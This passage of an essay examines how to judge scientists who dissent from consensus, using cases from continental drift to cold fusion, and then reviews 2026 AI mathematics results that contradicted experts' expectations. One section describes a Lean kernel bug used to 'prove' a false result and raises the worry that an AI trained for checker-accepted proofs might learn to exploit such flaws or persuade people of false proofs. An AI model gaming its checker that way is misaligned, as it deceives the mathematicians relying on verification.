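His better point is that it matters whether experts have examined a claim, because silence from those who have not is weak evidence against it. When he became interested in the risks of advanced AI around 2007, he found that no established AI expert was seriously worried, but none had studied the question and decided there was nothing to worry about. Experts on autism, by contrast, have studied whether vaccines cause it and firmly concluded that they do not.

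Persistence also does little to distinguish the dissenters who were right from those who were wrong. Marshall and Wegener persisted, but so did Blondlot with his N-rays and Duesberg with his claim that drugs, not HIV, cause AIDS. A dissenter needs some stubbornness to get a claim tested, but persisting after the claim has failed good tests is a bad sign.

### The quality of the evidence

In 1953 the American chemist and Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir gave a talk on what he called "the science of things that aren't so". The talk survives as Langmuir (1968), *Pathological Science*, which a colleague transcribed from a poor recording.

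One of his cases was an experiment by Bergen Davis and Barnes at Columbia University. In 1929 they reported that alpha particles, a kind of radiation, picked up electrons only when the electrons moved at certain exact speeds. A change of a hundredth of a volt reportedly made the effect vanish. Barnes measured it by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room.

Langmuir visited the laboratory and asked the assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes. From then on, the counts had nothing to do with the voltage. About half of the twelve readings were right, as one would expect from guessing. Barnes immediately said there must have been gas in the tube. Davis could not believe the result, and still presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences a few days later.

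Langmuir drew up six symptoms from cases like this one:

1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause produces no more.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect.
3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
5. They answer criticism with excuses invented on the spot.
6. Supporters grow to about half of those involved, then dwindle to almost none.

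The first symptom is probably the best. A real cause usually has a larger effect when there is more of it, but ten bricks supposedly charged with N-rays had no more effect than one. The second is weaker, because many real effects are hard to detect at first. In 1926, for example, no instrument could measure a continent moving a few centimetres a year. The fourth applies to some extent to anyone who contradicts a consensus, and nobody can observe the sixth until the dispute is nearly over.

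The fifth distinction depends on how dissenters explain results that count against them. Marshall and Warren said other laboratories had failed to grow their bacterium because technicians threw the cultures out too soon. Any laboratory could check this by waiting a few more days. Barnes, by contrast, blamed gas in the tube for bad readings from apparatus he had trusted that morning.

Langmuir looked only at claims that had failed, so he could not say how often his symptoms of pathological science also appear in true discoveries. People who list vindicated mavericks have the opposite problem, because they look only at claims that succeeded.

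His list suggests that dissenters are more likely to be right when the effect they report becomes clearer as measurements improve. Better instruments reduce error, so they should make a real effect stand out and a spurious one shrink. Warren's colleagues could not see his bacteria until he used a silver stain. In cold fusion experiments, by contrast, the more carefully physicists looked for neutrons, the fewer they found.

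Several independent lines of evidence should also count for a lot, because one mistake is unlikely to produce them all. Wegener's evidence came from ice deposits, mountain belts and gravity surveys, which could hardly all share one error. The evidence for polywater was not independent, because its strange density, boiling point and spectrum were all measured on the same kind of dirty sample.

A mechanism is less valuable than it seems. It can answer the objection that a claim is impossible, and it may lead to testable predictions. But people can invent a mechanism for something that does not exist, and often discover real effects long before they can explain them. Baez's crackpot index gives a theorist 10 points for complaining that a successful established theory lacks a "mechanism", so it seems fair not to demand one from dissenters whose evidence is otherwise good.

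### Why the experts might be wrong

Expert agreement is evidence, so anyone who rejects it should be able to explain how the experts came to agree on something false. In Econlib's *How confident should you be*, an economist writes that he occasionally receives articles disputing mainstream climate science. He says they would impress him more if the senders also explained why climatologists reject the argument and why the climatologists are mistaken.

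This standard seems good to me only when the explanation is specific. Marshall and Warren could point to an unsuitable stain, short incubation times and stomach tissue that decayed before anyone examined it. "The experts are biased" is too general because, as Hanson says, outsiders can see at least as many biases among contrarians.

Yudkowsky offers a more systematic way to find expert error in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He asks who would gain by correcting a mistake. Anyone who spots an error in the price of a major share can make a fortune by trading on it, which also corrects the price, so an amateur who thinks he has found such an error should doubt himself. Central banks lack this kind of correction. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and such a mistake could last for years because its governors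 received no bonus if the economy grew and nobody outside the bank could change its policy.

The Bank of Japan changed course in 2013 and began creating far more money. Yudkowsky reports that real growth then reached 2.3%. He calls the example cherry-picked, and it is weaker evidence than he suggests because growth nearly stopped the following year, after a rise in the sales tax. Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank, so Yudkowsky was taking sides in a dispute among economists rather than rejecting a consensus. He admits to failures too, including his support for the journalist Gary Taubes's theory of obesity.

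Yudkowsky defends taking sides in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, where he argues that picking the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than making an original contribution. That is surely true, but the person choosing still needs a way to recognise the right expert. He also warns that careless readers will find broken incentives wherever they look.

Bad incentives show where a mistake could survive, but not whether there is one or which alternative is true. Drug companies had little reason to promote cheap antibiotics for ulcers, but they also had little reason to promote useless remedies that nobody could patent.

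Any laboratory that confirmed cold fusion could have expected fame, money and perhaps a Nobel Prize. Hundreds of laboratories with those incentives tried and most found nothing, which was strong evidence against the claim.

Another way to find expert error, which Hanson recommends in *How to Be a Usually Right Contrarian*, is to learn the consensus in many fields and search for contradictions between them. When two fields contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Wegener did roughly this when he noticed that gravity measurements ruled out sunken continents while fossils required some past connection between today's continents.

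Deciding which field to believe is the hard part. By the 1890s the physicist Lord Kelvin had calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, while many geologists thought it must be much older. Physics was the more exact science, but the geologists were right. Hanson says that choosing "often isn't that hard", but his examples come from his own work on subjects such as alien civilisations, where nobody can yet check whether he chose correctly.

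### Decisive tests and outside support

Denis Rousseau, whose tests on his own sweat helped discredit polywater, reconsidered Langmuir's symptoms in *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992). He condensed them into two and added a third. The third, which he thinks matters most, is that researchers who have fooled themselves avoid the experiment that could prove them wrong, or refuse to accept the result when someone else does it.

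Years before Rousseau's tests, Boris Deryagin gave a colleague named Talrose 25 samples of polywater to analyze. Talrose found them full of fatty substances, but Deryagin replied that only those 25 were contaminated.

The obvious control for the cold fusion experiment was to run the same cell with ordinary water, which should not produce the reaction. Rousseau says Fleischmann and Pons examined only heavy water. The physicist Michael Salamon and a large team then spent more than five weeks in Pons's laboratory looking for the products of fusion. When they found none, Pons suggested that they should have searched harder.

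A dissenter's willingness to face an inexpensive, decisive test should be a fairly good sign that they are right, because someone with good private evidence expects to pass, while someone with private doubts has a reason to delay. The test result is better evidence, but outsiders often have to judge before anyone has run the test.

Support from competent outsiders should count, though less than one might hope, and it should count more if they have repeated the work rather than just vouched for a friend. At least 30 papers reported confirming N-rays, and a British group reported reproducing polywater, but neither turned out to be real.

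One of Langmuir's examples is the Allison effect. From 1927 Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed that he could identify chemicals by a tiny delay in their effect on light in a magnetic field. When Wendell Latimer, a chemist at Berkeley, decided to learn the method, his colleague G. N. Lewis bet him $10 that it didn't work. Latimer spent three weeks with Allison, then set up the apparatus back home. It worked so well that Lewis paid him. Latimer used it to report the discovery of tritium, but he could never repeat the result afterwards and didn't know why.

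Allison also passed a blind test, identifying all of the 20 or 30 solutions that colleagues had prepared and secretly labelled, but his method turned out not to work. Langmuir was recalling the test years later and may have missed some flaw in it, but if his account is roughly right, a false claim can have both competent outside support and a good test result.

### Four cases scored

The table scores two right dissents and two wrong ones on ten markers, using what people could have known at the date shown.

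| Marker | Drift, 1926 | Ulcers, end of 1984 | Cold fusion, June 1989 | Polywater, mid-1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant training | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Several independent lines of evidence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Specific account of the experts' error | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Workable mechanism | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Effect clearer with better measurement | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
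| Competent outside support | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cheap, decisive test that the dissenter welcomed | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Good earlier record | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ridicule | Yes | Some | Yes | Some |
| Persistence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these scores need explaining. Fleischmann and Pons were excellent electrochemists, and Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society, but they had little training in nuclear physics. They reported both heat and neutrons, but these two apparent lines of evidence contradicted each other because there were far too few neutrons to explain the heat. Wegener welcomed testing continental drift by measuring longitude, but the instruments of 1926 could not have detected the true movement.

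A dissenter's standing is a poor guide to whether the dissent is right. Marshall was a trainee with little track record, while both wrong dissents came from distinguished scientists. A proposed mechanism is no better a guide. Anyone who required one in 1926 would have rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift, and polywater at least had a proposed structure.

The evidence and the attitude to tests separate the cases much better. That is encouraging, but it proves little, because these same cases helped to suggest the markers. With ten markers and four cases, some agreement is likely by luck. Suppose that all ten were worthless and that each appeared or not like the toss of a coin. A given marker would appear in both right dissents and neither wrong one with a chance of 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the ten would do so is:

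1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48%

A fairer test needs cases that nobody used to choose the markers.

### Quasicrystals

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist at the US National Bureau of Standards, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed circles of ten bright spots. Crystallographers defined a crystal as a pattern of atoms that repeats at regular intervals, and such a pattern cannot have tenfold symmetry, for much the same reason that regular pentagons cannot tile a floor without leaving gaps.

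The usual explanation for a forbidden pattern was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at an angle. Shechtman looked for twins and found none, even when he examined very small areas. His colleague Ilan Blech later modeled how the atoms might be arranged. A journal rejected their first paper, but another published a version with two more co-authors in November 1984.

Other laboratories soon reproduced the pattern. Within weeks of the paper, the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of quasicrystals, in which atoms follow an orderly pattern that never exactly repeats. Linus Pauling still insisted that twinning explained the results. In 1987 researchers grew quasicrystals large enough to examine with X-rays, which crystallographers trusted more, and found the same forbidden symmetry.

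Shechtman had all but one of the markers that separated the first four cases. He had the right training, he tested for the most likely mistake himself, and anyone with an electron microscope could check his claim. His effect also survived better measurement. But in 1982 all his evidence came from one technique, so he lacked independent lines of evidence, the marker that had separated the earlier cases most clearly. He also had no mechanism and almost no outside support for two years.

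### Prions

Stanley Prusiner, a neurologist at the University of California, San Francisco, studied scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. Biologists agreed that anything infectious needs genes made of DNA or RNA to multiply. In 1982 Prusiner proposed that an infectious protein, which he called a prion, caused scrapie and might have no genes.

Stanley Prusiner had several kinds of evidence that a protein causes scrapie. His samples stayed infectious after treatments that destroy DNA and RNA, but became less infectious after treatments that damage proteins. As his team purified the samples, the infectivity stayed with one protein. In the 1960s, Tikvah Alper's group in London had found that the scrapie agent survived radiation that should have destroyed any genes.

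Prusiner did much worse on the other markers. He could not say how a protein would multiply. Critics pointed out that scrapie has distinct strains, as viruses do, and he had no good answer. Taubes, the journalist whose theory of obesity Yudkowsky endorsed, attacked him in a long magazine article in 1986.

There was no easy, decisive test either. It is hard to prove that a sample contains no genes, since a few might have escaped detection. Even measuring how infectious a sample was took dozens of mice and about a year, until Prusiner switched to hamsters and cut the time to about 70 days.

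Researchers discovered in 1985 that healthy animals also make the protein that Stanley Prusiner had blamed for scrapie. This suggested that the harmful form is a misfolded version that makes normal copies misfold too. In 1993 Charles Weissmann's group in Zurich reported that mice without the gene for the protein did not catch scrapie. Prusiner won a Nobel Prize in 1997, although a few researchers still suspected a hidden virus.

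None of these markers is necessary for a dissenter to be right, though each may still be more common among dissenters who are. A funder who required a cheap test would have rejected Prusiner, and one who required several lines of evidence might have rejected Shechtman in 1982.

### A wrong dissent for comparison

Shechtman and Prusiner were both right, so testing the markers also requires a dissenter who was wrong. Rousseau describes one, the French researcher Jacques Benveniste. In 1988 Benveniste reported in *Nature* that a substance that triggers allergic reactions still affected human blood cells after his team had put it through up to 120 successive tenfold dilutions. By then the solution almost certainly contained none of the substance, but Benveniste proposed that the water had kept an imprint of it.

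Benveniste had relevant training, and *Nature* had made him get other laboratories to repeat the work before it published the paper. But his main evidence came from counting stained cells by eye. The cells should also have released histamine, a chemical involved in allergies, but his team could not find any at high dilutions. *Nature*'s editor, a magician and a fraud investigator then visited the laboratory and kept the people counting from knowing which samples were which, and the effect disappeared. Benveniste had let the visitors in, which counts in his favour, but he did not accept that they had refuted him.

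The markers would have helped a cautious reader here, since the evidence was narrow and a second measurement contradicted it. Outside support would again have misled the reader. But Rousseau chose this case as an example of self-deception, so it is not a randomly selected failure.

### What researchers have counted

Few studies of dissenters have used large samples. The most ambitious is *Born to Rebel*, by the historian of science Frank Sulloway, which covered 3,890 scientists in 28 scientific revolutions. The New Yorker's *The Birth of an Idea* (1996) describes his main finding, that younger siblings support radical new theories more often than firstborns. By his figures, they were 4.4 times as likely to support Darwin when *On the Origin of Species* came out. He attributed this to firstborns siding with their parents' authority and younger children having to find another role.

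Even if this is correct, a theory's popularity among younger siblings might show that it is radical, but it does not help anyone decide whether it is true. Sulloway also found that younger siblings were nine times as likely to champion phrenology, the false theory that the shape of the skull reveals character.

A later commentary, *Sources of Scientific Innovation* (2009), generalizes the point. It divides innovations into types, including radical revolutions, technical innovations, and conservative innovations such as eugenics, and reports that different kinds of people support each type.

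Critics have also disputed the data. *Science, Sulloway, and Birth Order* (2016), an editorial in the journal *Politics and the Life Sciences*, describes legal threats and a delay of almost five years before the journal could publish a debate about Sulloway's book. The editorial's author tried to replicate Sulloway's study of Reformation martyrs and obtained markedly different data. The New Yorker had reported that younger siblings were 46 times as likely as firstborns to become Protestant martyrs.

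The failed replication concerned martyrs, not scientists, and Sulloway's responses appeared in the same issue. Still, it is a reason to distrust the other figures until someone independent has checked them. Later studies of many thousands of people found that birth order has little or no effect on most personality traits, which also makes his explanation less likely.

*In science "there is no bad publicity"* (Radicchi, 2012) provides more useful evidence, although it does not measure truth either. Radicchi examined 13 major journals and other outlets that print formal comments, which are short articles that mostly criticise an earlier paper. Papers that drew comments collected more citations than other papers from the same year. In *Physical Review Letters*, only 3% of papers had drawn a comment, but the five most cited of these were all among the journal's 16 most cited papers.

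His figures for another journal, *Physical Review D*, are complete enough to give a likelihood ratio. By definition, 5% of its papers are in the top 5% for citations, which is odds of 1 to 19. Among papers that drew a comment, 15% were in the top group, which is odds of 3 to 17. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a ratio of about 3.4. This ratio is for being highly cited, though, and someone judging a dissent would want one for being right.

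The two can differ a great deal, because scientists also cite papers to refute them. Radicchi names N-rays, cold fusion and Benveniste's water among the controversies that ended in rejection. He cannot tell whether comments attract citations or whether papers likely to be influential attract comments, though he favours the second explanation.

### Hindsight

Nobody has properly measured a likelihood ratio for any of the ten markers. Fano and Macchia's estimates for Wegener's evidence, for example, were judgements by people who already knew that continents move.

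Knowing how something turned out affects people's judgment of it more than most expect. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average. He told others that the British had won and asked how likely that had been, given the rest of the account, and their average was 57%. This tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was is called hindsight bias.

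Hindsight can bias every row of a table of markers, including the scores for the four cases. Someone who knows that Wegener was right is likely to see his ice deposits and mountain belts as independent lines of evidence, but might have called them coincidences if he had been wrong. Deryagin's confidence in his samples looks like evasion now, but if polywater had been real, biographers would praise him for ignoring a few dirty tubes.

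There are also far too few cases. If both of two right dissents have a marker, the share of all right dissents that have it could plausibly be as low as 16%. If neither of two wrong dissents has it, the share of all wrong dissents that have it could be as high as 84%. So a marker that perfectly separates four cases could still be more common among wrong dissents.

### A study that would measure a likelihood ratio

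A proper study would start with records made before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could choose one field and period, such as medicine from 1970 to 1990, and collect dissenting claims from conference abstracts, published comments, rejected manuscripts and grant applications. Rejected applications would be especially valuable because they include people historians have forgotten. The researchers would also need to define consensus, dissent and each marker in writing before looking at any cases.

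One group of judges would then score the markers, using only documents from the time with the names removed. These judges would come from other fields so that they seldom recognised a claim, and the researchers would drop any case that a judge did recognise. Two judges should score each case separately, since a marker they cannot agree on is not much use to a layperson. A different group, who had not seen the scores, would decide which claims later scientists had accepted on independent evidence.

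Because right dissents are rare, researchers could score every one in the archive, along with a random sample of the wrong ones rather than thousands of them. A sample is enough because the likelihood ratio depends only on the share of each group that has a marker. Suppose they scored 50 right dissents and 200 wrong ones, and found a marker in 40 of each group. The shares would be 80% and 20%, so the ratio would be 4, with a plausible range of about 3 to 5.5. They should then check the result on a second set of cases. They should also measure how often the markers occur together, which they need to know before they can safely multiply the ratios.

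Even then, a study like this could count dissenters as wrong only because nobody had tested their claims. Scientists can accept a claim only after somebody has tested it, and they prefer to test claims that already look promising. John Lykoudis was right that an infection causes ulcers, but his evidence was weak and nobody ran a trial of his treatment. If Marshall and Warren had not later tested the idea, the study would count him as wrong.

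This could make a worthless marker look excellent. Suppose 50 of 100 correct dissents have some marker. If scientists test all 50 of those but only five of the others, they will vindicate 55 claims, and 91% of them will have the marker, although the true share is 50%. A funding agency could correct for this by also paying to test a random sample of the dissents it would normally reject.

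## AI results that went against expert expectation

The record of contrarian AI claims is clearest in mathematics, where AI systems produced several results in 2026 that went against the expected answer. Mathematicians can often settle a dissenting claim in days or weeks because checking a proof requires no laboratory, while testing one in medicine or geology can take decades.

Four of the results in the table disproved a conjecture, a statement that mathematicians have proposed as true but have not proved. The November result settled how quickly a computer can multiply two large matrices (grids of numbers).

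| Month (2026) | Question | Expected answer | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Can points in a plane have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a grid gives? | No | Yes |
| July | Can another polynomial map always undo a polynomial map that stretches space equally everywhere? | Yes | Not in three or more dimensions |
| August | Does a certain algebra always identify the rigid group it came from? | Yes | No |
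| November | What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | 2 | 9/4 |
| December | Is every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere smoothly the same as that sphere? | Yes | No |

### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives somewhat more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs should stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

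In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. According to Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't*, the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version, with their reflections, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Noga Alon calls the conjecture "the common belief". It had never occurred to Timothy Gowers to try to disprove it. He had thought it very unlikely to be false, partly because it implies another conjecture, about how many different distances a set of points must have, which mathematicians had almost completely proved. That was weak support, because a false statement can have true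 consequences.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks belief in the conjecture helped make the counterexample harder to find. To find it, a mathematician had to doubt Erdős, rebuild his grid in more complicated number systems and know an advanced part of number theory. Jacob Tsimerman tried to build a counterexample and failed. But Bloom thinks most of the effort over 80 years went into proving the conjecture, so the lack of a counterexample was weaker evidence for it than it seemed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine mathematicians could have found one themselves, but says nobody had a particular reason to bring them together.

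The result also has a formal proof, written so that a program such as Lean can check every step. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that assumes two older theorems. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used ChatGPT to complete a version that assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. On a line, for example, the map from *x* to 3*x* + 1 stretches everything threefold, and subtracting 1 and then dividing by 3 undoes it. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original, in any number of dimensions.

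On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It turns three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, into three others, using these formulas from *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026):

- First number: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- Second number: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
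- Third number: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 at every point, so the conjecture implies that the map can be undone. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing *x* or *y* vanishes, so the map sends it to (−1/4, 0, 0).

Then try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2:

- First number: −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- Second number: −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
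- Third number: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0). No other map can undo this, because the result doesn't show which point it came from. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Anyone who knows school algebra can check the two points, and software can confirm the determinant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune that someone had checked the result in Lean before he woke up the next day (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). In the same article, Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, wished that someone could "tell a story" about why the example works. Two days later, a mathematician named Speyer gave a geometric explanation (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian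 conjecture in dimensions greater than two*).

It is harder to tell how firmly experts had believed the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes that two famous mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, each claimed a proof that contained an error. But it also quotes a 2017 forum comment that a smart undergraduate might just write down a counterexample. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) adds that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case. Experts probably believed the three-dimensional case less firmly than they believed Erdős's conjecture.

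### Connes's rigidity conjecture

A group is a mathematical description of a set of symmetries. Mathematicians can construct an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, but this usually loses some of the information in the group. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra keeps enough information to distinguish any two groups in one rigid class of infinite groups.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten open math problems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that one solution was an infinite family of different groups in Connes's class that all share one algebra.

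Most specialists had already stopped expecting the famous conjecture to hold in its original form. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains that after it was posed, mathematicians discovered many more groups of this class and came to see the conjecture as too broad. They had already proposed a narrower version for groups with more geometric structure, and these counterexamples do not settle that version.

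In September J. L. Nielsen argued that OpenAI's disproof was invalid. According to the abstract of Nielsen's paper, quoted in a Mastodon post (theHigherGeometer, 2026), Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and found two separate failures. Nielsen also checked both objections in Lean and concluded that "The conjecture remains open." Lean cannot accept both a theorem and its negation unless it has a bug, so at least one side's formal statements must have meant something different from what that side thought.

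Other counterexamples show that the conjecture is false even if Nielsen's criticism of the OpenAI proof is correct. Zhou had drafted one by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, with the help of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and then revised and checked the argument. Anthropic published another explicit pair of groups in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. The reference site MathWorld also lists the conjecture as disproved in Weisstein's entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*.

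Zhou describes OpenAI's construction as valid and says both constructions use the same general principle. In OpenAI's basic pair, one group contains a symmetry that returns everything to its starting position after exactly four repetitions, and the other group has none. The von Neumann algebra does not preserve that difference.

### Matrix multiplication and four-dimensional spheres

The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. Since 1969 researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2, the lowest value possible, because the answer alone contains *n*² numbers. This expectation was an extrapolation, since nobody had proved that 2 was achievable. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier's article *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not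 2* reports that outside researchers have re-proved the faster method and that OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

The December result depends on the difference between two ways that spaces can be the same. In topology, two spaces are the same if a continuous map between them can be reversed continuously. In smooth geometry, the map and its reverse must also be smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³, which is smooth, although its reverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero because it is infinitely steep there. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture stated that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere topologically also matches it smoothly. An internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the standard sphere topologically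 but not smoothly.

Topologists had studied possible counterexamples to the smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture for decades, so many of them had taken seriously the idea that it was false. Morrison (2026) says in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that one of OpenAI's two proofs follows a program Morrison helped develop.

### Expected answers and established facts

None of these results overturned a consensus, because mathematicians do not treat a statement as established until someone proves it. Erdős believed his unit distance conjecture but offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. As with P versus NP, people who believed these conjectures knew they were making a best guess. To overturn a consensus, an AI system would have to refute something like a theorem with a widely accepted proof.

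The five results are also a biased sample of AI mathematics, because they were chosen for contradicting expert expectation. The list leaves out results that experts expected, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude in November. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers.

Disproving mathematicians' conjectures may be easier for AI systems than proving them. Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved the unit distance conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had found a counterexample. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things. He also points out that AI systems have time to work hard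 on statements that seem unlikely to be true. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, noticed that most of the model's reasoning went into looking for a counterexample.

If Gowers is right, AI systems should prove experts wrong most often where the experts agree on an answer but few have looked hard for an exception.

### What a formal certificate guarantees

Lean uses a small core program called the kernel to check each step of a proof against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms, however unreliable the author is. Lean marks unproved steps with the word "sorry", and OpenAI's ten certificates from August contain none. This kind of check protects against hidden gaps better than a referee who reads a long proof once.

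The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, which was at issue in the dispute over Connes's conjecture. Sometimes the original question is vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Erdős's intended meaning was unclear when an AI system began solving that problem. Liu describes a similar dispute about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI released a certificate of about 230,000 lines showing that solutions can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Critics questioned whether its formal statement captured the informal one. Anyone can compare the two versions of a short statement like the Jacobian conjecture, but the comparison requires an expert when the statement depends on hundreds of definitions.

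A certificate also covers only the theorem stated in it. The Lean proof about four-dimensional spheres shows that the conjecture is false, but not that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, as OpenAI claims in its accompanying papers. The Lean proof also takes a different route from the proof based on Morrison's work, which had no certificate when Morrison wrote about it. Morrison joked that "maybe it is nonsense!" and then invited readers to help formalise it.

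Proof-checking software can itself have a bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes the explanation that the proof was invalid because it exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a false statement, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

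A second checker is not a complete safeguard either. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not have the same flaw, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit the Lean bug and a different bug in nanoda together. An honest mistake is unlikely to pass both checkers this way, but an AI model trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts might learn to look for such flaws.

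### Failures and the missing denominator

A certificate does not show that a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. The model had instead found published solutions that Bloom did not know about when he listed the problems as open. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Finding the papers was useful, but it did not show that the model could solve the problems itself.

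A year later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems. Within a day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on. Liu adds that OpenAI revised another fourteen within days and that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. A checking system Liu helped build found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Some of those mistakes may be easy to repair, as human errors in proofs sometimes are.

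These figures count errors among the results that OpenAI chose to release. To learn how often AI systems succeed, one also needs to know how many problems they tried. Three batches from 2026 provide some of that information:

| Batch | Problems attempted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia on Erdős problems, February | 700 listed as open | 5 apparently new solutions, 8 already in the literature |
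| First Proof, February | 10 small theorems from mathematicians' current research | About 5 correct from an OpenAI model, 6 accepted from Aletheia |
| OpenAI's manuscripts, October | About 4,000 | Results on 372, many of them unverified |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the Aletheia count; Liu puts the number of new solutions at four. Five out of 700 is about 0.7%, and 372 out of 4,000 is about 9%. The rise probably reflects real progress in those eight months, but the batches contained different problems and OpenAI's total includes unchecked work. The First Proof share is much higher partly because mathematicians chose theorems from their own research that they knew how to prove.

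These percentages don't measure how often AI systems are right when they contradict experts. The totals mix results that agree with expert opinion and results that contradict it, and they count problems attempted rather than claims made.

Laboratories add a selection effect by choosing what to announce. When OpenAI published the unit distance result, it did not disclose how many runs the model needed or which other problems it failed to solve. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who checked it, says the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood warns that the published success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. She thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

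Suppose a model claims to have disproved 50 conjectures and is right about five. If the laboratory checks them all and announces only those five, every announced claim is correct. But if someone asks the same model about a conjecture and receives an unchecked disproof, it has only a 10% chance of being correct. The laboratory's announcements are good evidence about the five conjectures but weak evidence about the model's next claim.

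### Claims that need experiments

In biology, medicine and most of physics, AI results have to be tested by experiment. In 2025 researchers at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread among many species of bacteria. Its top suggestion was that they use tails from different viruses, which the team had already found but not published.

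That was a successful prediction but not a dissent, because the suggestion contradicted no consensus among biologists. The team had also published part of the idea in 2023, so the system had earlier work to build on. The researchers could check the answer quickly only because they had already spent years on the experiments.

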